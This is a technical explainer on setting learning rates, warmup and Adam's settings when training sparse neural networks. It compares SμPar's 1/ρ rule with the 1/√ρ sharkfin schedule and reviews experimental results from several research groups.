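SμPar's benefit depends heavily on the baseline. In the small sweep, where SP and μP each used their best learning rate at every sparsity level, SμPar's loss was on average 0.8% lower than SP's and 2.1% lower than μP's, and it was the lowest of the three at most sparsity levels.

Dey and colleagues tested the parameterizations at large scale without retuning, training 610-million-parameter models on about 12 billion tokens at densities from 1 down to 1/128. The μP and SμPar models used the base settings from the 39-million-parameter model, and the SP models kept the SP values from the worked case at every density. At 99.2% sparsity, SμPar's loss was 11.9% lower than SP's and 1.9% lower than μP's.

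Most of the difference between 0.8% and 11.9% probably reflects the SP models' learning rate, which could increase with sparsity in the sweep but stayed at 0.0002 in the large test. Dey and colleagues attribute the widening gap in the large test mainly to increasingly unsuitable learning rates. They expect retuning to narrow the gap somewhat, but each run takes three to six hours on a Cerebras CS-3 system, or more than nine days on an Nvidia A100. Subtracting the two figures doesn't give the value of tuning, because they come from different models and one is an average over all sparsity levels while the other is for the most extreme level.

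The 11.9% also overstates what the density correction contributes. The two reported gaps imply that μP, which does not adjust for density, already had a loss about 10% lower than SP's. Some of that reduction comes from the higher learning rate that μP happened to give the hidden layers, but some may come from the embeddings. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) ran 16 ablations of the differences between SP and μP and identified the embedding learning rate as the key factor, because a low rate there can hold back the rest of the network. In the large-scale test, the embedding learning rate for μP and SμPar was 0.0162, which is 81 times SP's rate of 0.0002.

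Even without sparsity, SP averaged 46% on five tests of reading comprehension and general knowledge, slightly behind μP's 48%. The 1.9% gap between μP and SμPar is the cleaner measure of the density correction's effect, because the two differ only in that correction.

On the same tests, SμPar's advantage over SP was clearer than its advantage over μP. At 99.2% sparsity, the SμPar model averaged just over 40% and the SP model 34%, where guessing would give 30%. But μP and SμPar tied at 50% and 87.5% sparsity, and μP led 46% to 44% at 75% sparsity, mostly because of one test of yes-or-no questions.

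μP did worse than SP in the small sweep, even with the best learning rate for each, probably because a sweep of one overall rate cannot change the ratio of the hidden layers' learning rate to the embeddings' rate. At the sweep's width of 4096, this ratio is 1/16 under μP and 1 under SP, whatever the density. Under SμPar, it rises from 1/16 in the dense model to 1 at a density of 1/16 and 4 at a density of 1/64. SP therefore has the right ratio at a density of 1/16, while μP has it only when the model is dense. Raising μP's overall rate to suit the sparse layers also raises the embeddings' rate, even though that rate was already suitable. The hidden layers' initial weights can't explain the difference, because their standard deviation was 0.0217 in both cases.

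### Evidence from other groups

No other group appears to have published a repeat of the sweeps with static random masks. The closest independent test comes from Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*. Their models keep a constant density but replace some of their connections during training. For a Llama-style model with 1.92 billion parameters, the best dense learning rate was 2⁻¹¹. They tried three rates at each of two densities and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

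| Density | Best rate relative to dense | Perplexity at the best rate | Perplexity at the rates just below and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 4× | 17.19 | 17.39 and 17.24 |
| 1/8 | 8× | 18.26 | 18.32 and 18.31 |

These results match the 1/ρ rule. The sweep was narrow, with neighbouring rates only 19% apart, and at a density of 1/8 the differences are very small. At both densities, the best rate given in the paper's text is also one grid position away from the best rate in its table. Even so, the best rate is much closer to 1/ρ than to 1/√ρ, which would give factors of 2 and 2.8. The sweep didn't go low enough to test those factors.

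Wu and colleagues adopted the 1/ρ rule for density but not μP's 1/width rule. Their dense learning rate is proportional to the number of parameters to the power −0.25, so it falls more slowly than 1/width as the model widens. SμPar combines width and density into a single count of inputs, while their recipe scales the learning rate separately for each.

Xiao and colleagues, an overlapping team, scale the learning rate by 1/√ρ but compared this only with no scaling. At a density of 0.1, and with a separate warmup for newly added weights, the factor lowered the perplexity of a 350-million-parameter model from 27.67 to 25.85. This result supports a higher learning rate but provides little evidence about the exponent.

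*The Journey Matters* (2025), however, tested more than 80 configurations of sparse pre-training, in which a model starts dense and loses weights along the way, and found that the initial dense model's learning rate and batch size worked best. Neurons in these models still have many inputs for part of the training. The result suggests that SμPar shouldn't be applied to every model that ends up sparse, but it doesn't contradict the derivation for a fixed mask.

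*Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) extends μP to mixture-of-experts models. It keeps the active fraction of experts constant when scaling up, and predicts that settings will not transfer if that fraction changes, because each expert then receives a different share of the tokens in a batch. This effect does not arise in SμPar, because under a static mask every remaining weight is still applied to every token and only the number of weights changes.

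### Where the derivation stops applying

SμPar assumes that the nonzero weights are a random sample from a Gaussian distribution, which a static random mask ensures at the start of training. A mask that keeps the largest weights preserves more of the dense network's signal, and Dey and colleagues found that SμPar overcorrected in tests with changing masks. They did not test the 2:4 pattern that Nvidia hardware supports, in which two of every four weights are nonzero, but they expect SμPar to work for it because each row and column keeps the same density on average.

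The stable optimum near 2⁻⁶ might drift in a full-length training run. The learning-rate sweeps lasted 1169 steps, and the 610-million-parameter runs were ten times longer but used a single base rate. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites recent findings that μTransfer works mainly early in training and needs adjustments to weight decay to hold for longer.

The derivation relies on the law of large numbers, which is its most serious limit for extremely sparse models. At a width of 2048 and a density of 1/1000, a neuron has only about two inputs on average. Dey and colleagues leave the case of few inputs to future work.

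Even with a random mask, many neurons would be far from that average, because the number of inputs per neuron approximately follows a Poisson distribution:

| Average inputs per neuron | Typical spread around the average | Neurons with no inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | ±8 (13%) | Practically none |
| 16 | ±4 (25%) | About 1 in 9 million |
| 2 | ±1.4 (71%) | About 1 in 7 |

If neurons had two inputs on average, about one in 20 would have five or more. One could scale each neuron's learning rate by its number of inputs, but the sum would still have too few terms to average out.

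The formulas also give implausible settings at this density. With two inputs per neuron, the base values above give a learning rate of 2.1 and an initial standard deviation of 0.98, so one full step would be about twice the size of a typical weight. The step is larger than the weight below about nine inputs per neuron. The lowest density that Dey and colleagues tested had 16 inputs per neuron, not far above nine, so their results offer little support for using the rule at a density of 1/1000.

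The derivation leaves epsilon out of the Adam update. Gao and colleagues use an epsilon of 0.1, which makes weights with small gradients take much smaller steps, so the factor of 1/ρ no longer guarantees the intended change in the output.

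## How should the learning rate change while weights are being removed?

The learning rate should rise as a model loses weights, but when training keeps the largest weights, it should probably rise more slowly than under SμPar's 1/ρ rule. Gao and colleagues multiply their learning rate by 1/√L0 as L0 falls, so reducing density from 1 to 1/1000 raises the rate by a factor of about 32, compared with 1000 under the 1/ρ rule. They found that some such increase was necessary, but there is little evidence for the square root in particular.

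### Tests with changing masks

Dey and colleagues derived SμPar for random masks that stay fixed, then tested it with two popular methods that change the mask during training:

- RigL (short for *Rigging the Lottery*) keeps the density constant. At regular intervals, it drops the smallest active weights and activates the same number of masked-out weights, choosing those with the largest gradients. In the test, it updated the mask every 100 steps with a drop fraction of 30%.
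- Gradual magnitude pruning starts from a dense network and removes the smallest weights in stages. In the test, it also updated the mask every 100 steps and followed a cubic schedule, which removes weights quickly at first and slowly near the target.

The model had two layers and a width of 1024, and each run lasted 1169 steps. For each method, the researchers swept the learning rate at several sparsity levels with three random seeds.

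No parameterization kept the best learning rate stable. Under SP and μP, sparser models again needed higher rates. Under SμPar, the best base rate fell as sparsity rose, which Dey and colleagues call "overcorrecting". SμPar already multiplies the hidden layers' rate by 1/ρ, so a falling base rate means the actual rate should grow more slowly than 1/ρ. As a made-up example, if the best base rate fell from 2⁻⁶ to 2⁻⁸ as density fell from 1 to 1/16, the hidden layers' actual rate would rise by a factor of 4 instead of 16, which matches a 1/√ρ rule.

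If the best learning rate grows as a power of 1/ρ, the SP results suggest an exponent above 0 and the SμPar results suggest one below 1. These bounds are loose and come from different setups. SμPar also enlarges the initial weights and raises only the hidden layers' rate, whereas a sweep under SP changes the embeddings' rate too.

In the gradual pruning test, the network starts dense, so it doesn't need larger initial weights yet. If the initial weights are set for a final density of 1/64, they are eight times too large at the start, which could by itself favor a lower learning rate. Dey and colleagues don't say which density they used for the correction in these runs. RigL avoids this problem because its networks have the target density from the first step, so its results are more reliable evidence. Its mask changed at most 11 times, at one update per 100 steps, and that was enough to move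 the optimal learning rate.

### Why magnitude selection needs a smaller correction

Dey and colleagues attribute the overcorrection to the weights that remain after pruning. A random mask removes large and small weights alike, so the remaining weights still follow a Gaussian distribution. A magnitude mask removes the weights near zero, leaving a group of large positive weights and a group of large negative ones. These carry more of the dense network's signal than a random sample of the same size would, so activations and gradients shrink less.

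The table estimates how much less, assuming that a layer's weights are Gaussian just before the mask applies and that its inputs are independent. It gives the typical size of the layer's output after masking, relative to 1 for the dense layer. The last column shows how far SμPar's larger initial weights, which compensate for a random mask, would overshoot with a magnitude mask.

| Density | Output size, random mask | Output size, largest weights kept | Overshoot |
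|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 1.4× |
| 1/10 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 2.1× |
| 1/100 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 2.9× |
| 1/1000 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 3.6× |

If the next layer receives inputs that are 3.6 times too large, one step changes its output 3.6 times too much, and a lower learning rate would compensate. Normalization between blocks removes part of this effect. But training may spread the weights more unevenly than a Gaussian, in which case the largest weights would preserve even more of the signal than in the table.

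The argument for a higher learning rate depends on the number of inputs each neuron sums, which is the same under both kinds of mask. Magnitude selection therefore weakens this argument less than it weakens the argument for larger initial weights.

### The sharkfin schedule

The models of Gao and colleagues combine features of both methods. Their density falls during training, as in gradual pruning, and a masked-out weight can return, as in RigL. Their learning rate at step t is

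$$\eta_t = \eta_{\mathrm{peak}}\; b(t)\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{L_0(t)}}$$

where b(t) is an ordinary schedule that rises to 1 during warmup and then decays, L0(t) is the number of nonzero weights allowed at that step, and η_peak is the constant that they tune. They call this the sharkfin schedule. Within one run the size of the network is fixed, so 1/√L0 is proportional to 1/√ρ, and dividing by its value for the dense network turns the factor into exactly 1/√ρ.

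The next table gives the schedule for a density that falls linearly from 1 to 1/1000 over the first half of training, with a 1% warmup and assuming b(t) decays linearly to zero. Rates are multiples of the peak of b(t), and the last column shows the rates with a factor of 1/ρ instead.

| Share of training completed | Density | b(t) alone | With 1/√ρ (sharkfin) | With 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
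| 10% | 0.80 | 0.91 | 1.02 | 1.14 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 1.07 | 1.5 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.61 | 1.35 | 3.0 |
| 45% | 0.10 | 0.56 | 1.75 | 5.5 |
| 49% | 0.021 | 0.52 | 3.6 | 25 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 0.51 | 16 | 505 |
| 75% | 0.001 | 0.25 | 8.0 | 253 |
| 90% | 0.001 | 0.10 | 3.2 | 101 |

The learning rate is almost flat for the first quarter of training because the growing factor cancels the decay. It then rises steeply to a sharp peak and falls linearly. Gao and colleagues plot the schedule for the same warmup and annealing period.

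Most of the increase in learning rate happens very quickly. A linear schedule removes the same number of weights at every step, so near the end each removal is a large share of the weights that remain. The last tenfold cut in density, from 1/100 to 1/1000, takes less than half a percent of training, so in a run of 10,000 steps the learning rate would triple in about 45 steps.

The cubic schedule of gradual magnitude pruning would raise the learning rate more gradually. With the same start, end and 1/√ρ factor, the rate would be 2.1 times the base peak at 25% of training, 6.4 times at 40% and 12 times at 45%, before leveling off near 16 times. The cubic schedule would also remove weights sooner, leaving about 1/8 of them at the point where linear annealing leaves half.

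Gao and colleagues found a bug that made the embeddings, the output matrix and the biases go from dense to sparse within relatively few steps in the middle of training, instead of following the schedule. They left it in because fixing it seemed to make the models very slightly less capable and less interpretable. The learning rate therefore did not closely track the density of those parameters, and this apparently did little harm.

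### What the annealing experiments found

Gao and colleagues trained models with and without annealing, varied the share of training that annealing took up, and replaced the sharkfin schedule with an ordinary warmup and decay. They report that the 1/√L0 factor is "necessary to get any benefit" from annealing, but they don't quantify the benefit in the text.

The ordinary schedule lowers the rate as training proceeds, which may explain this. If the sparse half of training works best when it starts at a rate of 0.016, the sharkfin schedule in the table would train the dense network at a peak of only 0.001. An ordinary schedule would need a peak of 0.032 to reach 0.016 by the halfway point, which could make the dense network unstable. Lowering the peak protects the dense phase but makes the steps in the sparse phase too small. A model that is sparse from the start avoids this compromise because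 a single rate suits its whole run.

This is good evidence that the learning rate should rise relative to an ordinary schedule, but it gives little evidence about which exponent to use, because the comparison was with a schedule that had no factor.

The experiment on annealing length is harder to interpret, because under the sharkfin schedule a longer annealing period also changes the learning rate. If annealing ends at 80% of training, as it did for the largest and sparsest models, the ordinary part of the schedule has decayed much further by then, so the rate peaks at about 6.4 times the base peak instead of 16 times. The longer period may have helped because weights were removed more gradually, or because the peak was lower.

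Some pruning methods train the model for longer at higher sparsity. ETAPS, the method in *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026), prunes large language models in 32 stages over 4096 optimizer steps. Sparsity follows the cubic schedule from stage to stage, but the gap between stages grows from 8 steps to 248. The longest gaps therefore come at the sparsity levels where the linear schedule of Gao and colleagues removes the largest share of the remaining weights per step.

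### Within a run and between runs

The 1/√L0 factor sets how much higher the learning rate is in a run's sparse phase than in its dense phase. It also sets how the rate differs between runs whose models have different final densities or widths.

Setting the learning rate for different final densities depends little on the square-root factor being right, because the sweeps tune η_peak afresh for every experiment and so make up for errors in the factor. One could test the factor between runs by comparing the best values of η_peak at several final densities and checking whether they agree. Gao and colleagues don't cite such a comparison to support the factor.

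The factor treats width differently from density. In a model with a fixed number of layers, L0 is roughly proportional to ρ times the width squared. The factor is therefore proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{L_0}} \;\propto\; \frac{1}{\text{width}\times\sqrt{\rho}}$$

while SμPar's rule is 1/(width × ρ). The two rules agree about width and disagree only about density. If a model doubles in width at the same L0, SμPar therefore doubles the learning rate, while the 1/√L0 factor leaves the rate at the end of annealing unchanged.

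A sweep over η_peak can't choose the shape of the learning rate curve, because η_peak only scales the whole curve. When annealing takes half of training, the sparse phase takes the other half and produces the final model, so a sweep would probably settle on a rate that suits the sparse phase. The dense phase's rate then depends on the exponent of ρ. If the rate is 0.016 halfway through training, the dense phase's peak is about 0.001 with the 1/√ρ factor and about 0.00003 with the 1/ρ factor. At 0.00003, the dense network might learn very little before it loses most of its weights.

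### Why a square root?

Gao and colleagues give no derivation of the square root. Several explanations are possible, and some fit the evidence better than others.

If the inputs' contributions to a change in the output are independent of each other, the counting argument gives 1/√ρ. Independence is plausible at a density of 1/1000, where each neuron has about two inputs, but less so for the dense network at the start. In the earlier made-up example, where the contributions partly line up, the rate should rise sevenfold as the number of inputs falls from 2048 to 256, close to the eightfold rise under the 1/ρ rule. From 16 inputs to two, it should rise threefold, close to the 2.8-fold rise under the 1/√ρ rule. Over the whole range from 2048 inputs to two, it should rise about 150-fold, compared with 32-fold under the 1/√ρ rule and 1024-fold under the 1/ρ rule. On this account, no single power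 of ρ is right for an entire annealing run.

Magnitude selection might also reduce the increase a model needs, since activations shrink less. But at a density of 1/1000, the overshoot in the earlier table is only 3.6 times, while the two rules differ by a factor of about 32, so with Gaussian weights this effect explains only part of the gap. The effect also has more to do with SμPar's enlarged initial weights than with the learning rate.

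A stronger reason to avoid 1/ρ is that the learning rate also affects how stable a magnitude mask is. A masked-out weight returns when a single step carries it past the mask threshold. Suppose, as an invented example, that the weights have a standard deviation of 0.02 at the end of annealing and the base peak is 0.001. If the weights are Gaussian, keeping one in 1000 puts the threshold at about 0.066. With the 1/√ρ factor, the largest typical step is about 0.016, so masked-out weights stay out. With the 1/ρ factor, the step could reach 0.5. Any masked-out weight with a strong, steady gradient would then jump past the threshold, and one step could replace much of the mask. This can't happen with a static mask, so a rule that works for static masks can be too aggressive here.

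Trained weights are probably larger than in this example, and a low learning rate may also stop useful connections from returning. Gao and colleagues believe their method doesn't explore different masks as efficiently as it could. Counting how many connections change per step under each factor would test this explanation directly.

The large epsilon is the least convincing candidate. With ε at 0.1, the step of a weight with a small gradient is roughly proportional to that gradient. Dey and colleagues found that gradients shrink with sparsity under SP and μP, at least with random masks, so the learning rate would need to rise more steeply to compensate. It could rise more slowly than 1/ρ if gradients grew as the model became sparser, because the steps would then lengthen by themselves.

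### A correction inside the optimizer

Some optimizers scale each step by the size of the weights, so zeroed weights distort the learning rate. Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models* with Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam. Adafactor multiplies each step by the root-mean-square (RMS) of the weights in the matrix and also limits the RMS of the update.

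Frantar and colleagues trained vision transformers and T5 language models at sparsities of up to 87.5%, using gradual magnitude pruning on a cubic schedule between 25% and 75% of training. At 87.5% sparsity, seven of every eight entries in a matrix are zero, so the root-mean-square size of the whole matrix is √8, or 2.8, times smaller than that of the nonzero weights alone. The optimizer scales its steps by this size, which makes them 2.8 times too short for the remaining weights. According to Dey and colleagues, Frantar and colleagues fixed this by computing both root-mean-square values the optimizer uses over the unpruned weights only.

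The change to the weight average makes the step exactly 1/√ρ times as large as with the uncorrected optimizer. The increase over the dense phase of the same run is smaller. Under the earlier Gaussian assumption, the surviving eighth of the weights has about twice the root-mean-square size of the dense matrix, so the step roughly doubles. The sharkfin factor would multiply it by 2.8 and SμPar by eight.

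Dey and colleagues object that this fix is only partial because it doesn't stop activations from growing with width. At higher sparsity (a density of 1/64), Frantar and colleagues sometimes saw slightly worse results, which they attributed to imperfections in pruning and optimization.

### Rules for masks that change at constant density

The 1/ρ rule of Wu and colleagues and the 1/√ρ rule of Xiao and colleagues are meant for training that drops the smallest weights and regrows others at random. Density stays constant during this training, so both rules describe only how the learning rate should differ between runs with different densities.

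The two rules give quite different learning rates. The dense learning rate was about 0.0005 for both Wu and colleagues' 1.92-billion-parameter model and Xiao and colleagues' one-billion-parameter model. At a density of 1/8, the best rate Wu and colleagues found was about 0.0039, while Xiao and colleagues' rule gives 0.0014.

The result from Wu and colleagues also seems to conflict with the RigL test, in which SμPar's 1/ρ scaling was too strong. One possible reason is that RigL regrows the weights with the largest gradients, so its masks become less random than they would with random regrowth. Another is that SμPar combines the 1/ρ scaling with larger initial weights, while Wu and colleagues' recipe changes only the learning rate.

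An ablation by Xiao and colleagues points to another limit on the learning rate when masks change. They trained a 350-million-parameter model with and without the 1/√ρ factor, and with and without a short warmup for newly regrown weights. The table shows perplexity (lower is better).

| Density | Factor 1/√ρ | No warmup for regrown weights: dense rate → scaled rate | With that warmup: dense rate → scaled rate |
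|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4× | 24.71 → 24.79 | 22.52 → 21.61 |
| 0.3 | 1.8× | 26.38 → 25.05 | 24.08 → 22.93 |
| 0.2 | 2.2× | 27.87 → 26.53 | 25.59 → 23.93 |
| 0.1 | 3.2× | 28.98 → 28.20 | 27.67 → 25.85 |

At a density of 0.1, raising the learning rate to 3.16 times the dense rate lowers the perplexity by 1.82 with the warmup but by only 0.78 without it. A likely reason is that a newly regrown weight can take a first step of about 3.16 times the learning rate, which at the higher rate is about ten times the dense rate. The best rate for a changing mask may therefore depend on how the optimizer updates new weights as well as on the density.

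The next table sets the rules side by side.

| Source | How the mask changes | Change to the step size | Lowest density trained with the rule | Alternative tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dey and colleagues | It stays fixed | 1/ρ, with larger initial weights | 1/128 | No density correction |
| Wu and colleagues | Smallest weights drop out, random ones return | 1/ρ | 1/16 | Rates within 19% of the best |
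| Xiao and colleagues | Smallest weights drop out, random ones return | 1/√ρ | 1/10 | No density correction |
| Gao and colleagues | Only the largest weights stay, and density falls | 1/√L0, plus a sweep | About 1/1000 | An ordinary schedule |
| Frantar and colleagues | Smallest weights drop out, and density falls | Adafactor's averages cover unpruned weights only | 1/8 in the main experiments | Not a test of exponents |

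None of these groups compared 1/ρ with 1/√ρ in the same model. The sharkfin schedule is the only one of these rules that its developers used at densities anywhere near 1/1000, so it is a sensible starting point for reaching that density. The exponent is also worth tuning. One could replace 1/√ρ with 1/ρ^a, try values of a such as 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and sweep η_peak separately for each.

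## Why does warmup matter, and should it be longer for sparse models?

Warmup lets a network train at a higher peak learning rate than it could tolerate from the first step. There is little evidence that sparse models need longer warmups, even though they need higher peak rates. One experiment varied warmup length and sparsity together and found that long warmups did more harm at higher sparsity. However, it pruned a model that had already been trained, so the result may not hold for sparse models trained from scratch.

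### What warmup does

A common explanation for why warmup helps is that Adam's averages are unreliable at the start. After one step, the second moment v holds a single squared gradient, so the size of each weight's step depends on one noisy batch. Warmup keeps the steps small, which limits the effect of these unreliable averages until they include more data.

Kalra and Barkeshli (2024) disagree in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*. They found that Adam is unstable early in training at high learning rates even with large batches, whose gradients contain little noise. They attribute the instability to sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most.

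Suppose a weight sits at a distance x from the bottom of a valley with curvature h. One step of plain gradient descent changes the distance to

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\eta h)\,x_t$$

Gradient descent is stable only when the learning rate η is below 2/h, where h is the curvature of the loss. If h is 100, the limit is 0.02. A rate of 0.015 halves the distance to the minimum at each step, while a rate of 0.03 doubles it. Adam has a similar limit, which is 38/h at β1 = 0.9, but here h is the curvature measured after Adam has rescaled each weight's step.

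If the learning rate goes slightly over the limit, the network usually recovers. The loss rises for a few steps, which pushes the weights into a flatter region where the same learning rate is stable. Warmup approaches the limit gradually, so these increases in loss stay small. In some networks the curvature also falls by itself early in training, and a slow warmup gives it time to fall. If the learning rate starts far above the limit, an Adam run may never improve much on its initial loss.

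In these experiments, the largest benefit of warmup by far was making higher peak learning rates usable. At a fixed peak rate, a longer warmup helped only slightly.

*Why Do We Need Warm-up?* (Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. It assumes that the curvature is at most a linear function of how far the loss is above its minimum. The safe learning rate then rises as the loss falls, which produces a warmup without a preset length. A schedule based on this idea has one parameter to tune, and it matched a tuned linear warmup on language and vision models.

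### Why a transformer's first steps are too large

*Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2024) trained a dense GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters for 5000 steps at various peak learning rates and warmup lengths. It used the same β1, β2 and weight decay as Gao and colleagues, but the usual epsilon of 1e-8.

Runs without warmup learned faster at first, then fell behind and never caught up. Even a short warmup closed much of the gap. The researchers identify three reasons why early steps are too large.

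**Adam's bias correction.** The correction that enlarges m early in training is the right size if the gradient is constant, but too large if gradients vary from batch to batch. If successive gradients are independent, the correction makes steps too large by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\beta_1^t}{1-\beta_1^t}}$$

With β1 at 0.9, this is 4.4 at the first step, 1.4 at the tenth and 1.1 at the twentieth.

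A neuron's weights start small, so the same step turns them through a larger angle than it would if they were larger. In this model, the angle per step was largest at the start of training.

Early in training, the gradients of most samples point in the same direction because the model still has to learn things that apply to nearly every token. The network's activations therefore change faster than they do later, when the gradients of different samples partly cancel.

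The team tested these explanations by changing the optimizer. Keeping the overall size of each step constant reduced the benefit of warmup, but a significant benefit remained. Warmup became largely or entirely unnecessary when they also controlled the angle of each neuron's update and either scaled steps by the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio or used more momentum.

Kalra and Barkeshli expect warmup to help little in networks that start in a flat region, including standard transformers with normalization layers. But Kosson and colleagues found a large gain in one of these transformers, so curvature at the start of training probably doesn't fully explain why warmup helps.

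### Warmup when the model starts dense

Gao and colleagues report that warming up over the first 1% of training is critical for stability at higher learning rates and substantially improves the best loss. They found that a longer warmup works slightly better. Both results fit those of Kalra and Barkeshli, who found that warmup helps a lot by making higher learning rates usable, and that lengthening it further helps a little.

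But these ablations are weak evidence about how warmup should depend on sparsity. When the density falls linearly over the first half of training, the model is still 98% dense at the end of a warmup that lasts 1% of training. The warmup therefore stabilizes a nearly dense network, whether the final density is 1/10 or 1/1000.

The final density could still matter indirectly, because a peak learning rate that suits the sparse phase may be too high for the dense network without warmup.

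The 1% warmup also doesn't cover the later rise in learning rate under the sharkfin schedule. With a target density of 1/1000, the learning rate rises from 3.6 to 16 times the base peak during the 1% of training just before annealing ends. This is about 12 times as fast per step as the original warmup.

This late rise is less dangerous than a cold start at the same rate, because Adam's averages have settled by then and the surviving weights are the largest ones. If the weights were Gaussian before masking, the survivors are about 3.6 times the typical size. Relative to the size of a weight, a full step would then be about 4.5 times as large as at the end of warmup, rather than 16 times.

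On the other hand, removing weights can raise the loss. If the condition proposed by Alimisis and colleagues still holds this late in training, a higher loss allows more curvature, which lowers the safe learning rate while the schedule is raising the actual one. They tested the condition mainly early in training, so this is only a possible concern.

Removing weights more slowly near the end would soften the rise. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared a cubic removal schedule with a linear one when pruning OPT-125M, a small pretrained language model. The cubic schedule gave lower perplexity on WikiText-2, at 43.8 against 47.5 for 90% sparsity and 30.8 against 31.6 for 70%. The learning rate in these runs didn't include a density factor, so the cubic schedule helped even without a sharp late rise to soften.

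### Gradient clipping

Gao and colleagues also call gradient clipping essential for stability. They cap the gradient's root-mean-square size at 1. Unlike warmup, which limits every step for a period chosen in advance, clipping works throughout training but limits only unusually large gradients. It could therefore help if removing many connections near the end of annealing causes a spike.

Clipping might seem unnecessary with Adam, which already divides each gradient by its typical size. But that typical size is an average over past steps, so Adam adapts to a sudden spike only partly. Suppose a weight's gradients usually have a size of 1, and a single bad batch produces a gradient of 100. With β1 at 0.9, β2 at 0.95 and a negligible epsilon, two things happen:

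- The first moment m retains part of the spike. Over the following steps, the weight moves a total of about 6η in the direction that the bad batch favored.
- √v jumps to about 22, so ordinary gradients have only about 1/22 of their usual effect. It takes roughly 120 steps for v to return to near its normal level.

Kalra and Barkeshli similarly warn that Adam's memory can retain early instabilities. Clipping the spike reduces both effects.

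However, gradient clipping can't replace warmup. Adam's first step is about the size of the learning rate η for any gradient well above epsilon, so clipping the gradient barely changes it. Making that step smaller requires a lower learning rate, which warmup provides.

Gao and colleagues' clipping limit is also looser than it looks. They cap the root-mean-square size of the gradient at 1, whereas many language-model recipes cap its total length at 1. Their typical model has about 400 million entries in its hidden matrices, so a root-mean-square size of 1 corresponds to a total length of about 20,000. Either their gradients are much larger than usual or clipping affects only extreme spikes. The size of typical gradients also determines how much an epsilon of 0.1 matters, which the next section discusses.

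### Should sparser models warm up for longer?

The case for a longer warmup is strongest with a static mask, because the model is sparse from the first step. Under SμPar at a density of 1/128, a full step is 11 times as large, relative to the initial weights, as in a dense model of the same width. A linear warmup would have to last 11 times as long, or 11% of training instead of 1%, for the relative step size to grow as slowly as in the dense model.

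But agreement between samples, another reason Kosson and colleagues give, should matter less in a sparse model. Aligned contributions can change a neuron's output √n times as much as independent ones, where n is the number of inputs. That factor is about 45 for 2048 inputs but only 4 for 16, so a sparse neuron's output has less room to change unusually fast early in training.

Experience with wider networks also suggests that warmup length doesn't have to follow the relative step size. Under μP, a full step shrinks relative to the initial weights as the network gets wider, yet Dey and colleagues note that the best learning-rate schedule stays the same. They swept the peak learning rate and the initial weight size across sparsity levels, so their results don't show whether the best warmup length also stays the same as sparsity changes.

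In their lottery ticket experiments, Frankle and Carbin (2018) looked for sparse subnetworks that could train well from their original initial weights. In deeper image classifiers trained at high learning rates, they found these subnetworks only with warmup. *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022) describes warmup as a form of pre-training that allows higher learning rates later. These papers indirectly support using warmup when the learning rate is high, but they don't support making it longer as density falls.

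#### Warmup for individual weights

When a mask changes during training, newly activated weights may need their own warmup. Xiao and colleagues saw the loss spike after each mask update. Removing weights without activating new ones caused no spikes, and keeping the old Adam averages for newly activated weights mostly or entirely prevented the spikes.

The spikes occur because the first steps of new weights are too large, about 3.16η at β2 = 0.999. Adam's averages m and v start at zero for these weights, but the optimizer's step counter is already high, so Adam no longer corrects for this. If a new weight's gradient stays constant, its steps grow to about 6.6η after a dozen updates, because m approaches its steady value much faster than v does.

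Xiao and colleagues restart the step counter for each new weight and raise its learning rate linearly over W steps. At a density of 0.2, a W of 10 worked best, and longer warmups didn't help further. They didn't report varying W at other densities, and their main warmup lasted 10% of training at every density.

Gao and colleagues' magnitude masking avoids this problem because masked-out weights keep their Adam averages. Their lower β2 of 0.95 would also help if someone discarded the averages to save memory. With a constant gradient, a new weight's first step would be only 0.45η, and its later steps would never exceed about 1.1η.

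#### An experiment with longer warmups

Jang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on warmup length. They pruned OPT-125M over the first half of a 4000-step run, using the cubic schedule, and tried warmups of 10% to 50% of the run. Any warmup was better than none, but perplexity got worse as the warmup got longer, and the effect was stronger at higher sparsity.

They explain that pruning had already removed most of the weights while the learning rate was still low, so the model couldn't recover. Their formula for the cubic schedule gives the following values for a target of 90%, if pruning starts at the first step:

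| Length of warmup | Sparsity when the learning rate reaches its peak |
|---|---|
| 10% (400 steps) | 44% |
| 20% (800 steps) | 71% |
| 30% (1200 steps) | 84% |
| 40% (1600 steps) | 89% |
| 50% (2000 steps) | 90% |

The learning rate rises linearly to its peak and then falls linearly to zero, so its average is half the peak for every warmup length. A lower average rate therefore can't explain the result, and a longer warmup even raises the rate in the second half of the run. Warmup length does change the rate during pruning, which supports the team's explanation.

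Jang and colleagues also kept the warmup at 400 steps when sparser models needed higher peak learning rates. For LLaMA-2-7B, the peak was 0.00005 at 70% sparsity and 0.0005 at 99%. This tenfold increase evidently didn't require a longer warmup, although they tested other lengths only on OPT-125M.

The experiment doesn't show whether sparse models trained from scratch should have a longer warmup. A pretrained model needs warmup partly to protect what it has already learned, and with a static mask, a long warmup can't interfere with pruning because there is none. For models that start dense, the result mainly suggests that many weights shouldn't be removed before the learning rate has risen. Under Gao and colleagues' linear schedule, 90% of the weights would remain at the end of a 5% warmup, so a longer one could be tried.

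## What does Adam's epsilon do to weights that are rarely active?

Epsilon (ε) sets how strongly small gradients change the weights. At the usual value of 1e-8, small gradients produce updates about as large as those from large gradients. At 0.1, the value Gao and colleagues use, they produce much smaller updates, so weights that seldom affect the loss learn slowly. Under magnitude masking, ε also affects which connections a model can gain.

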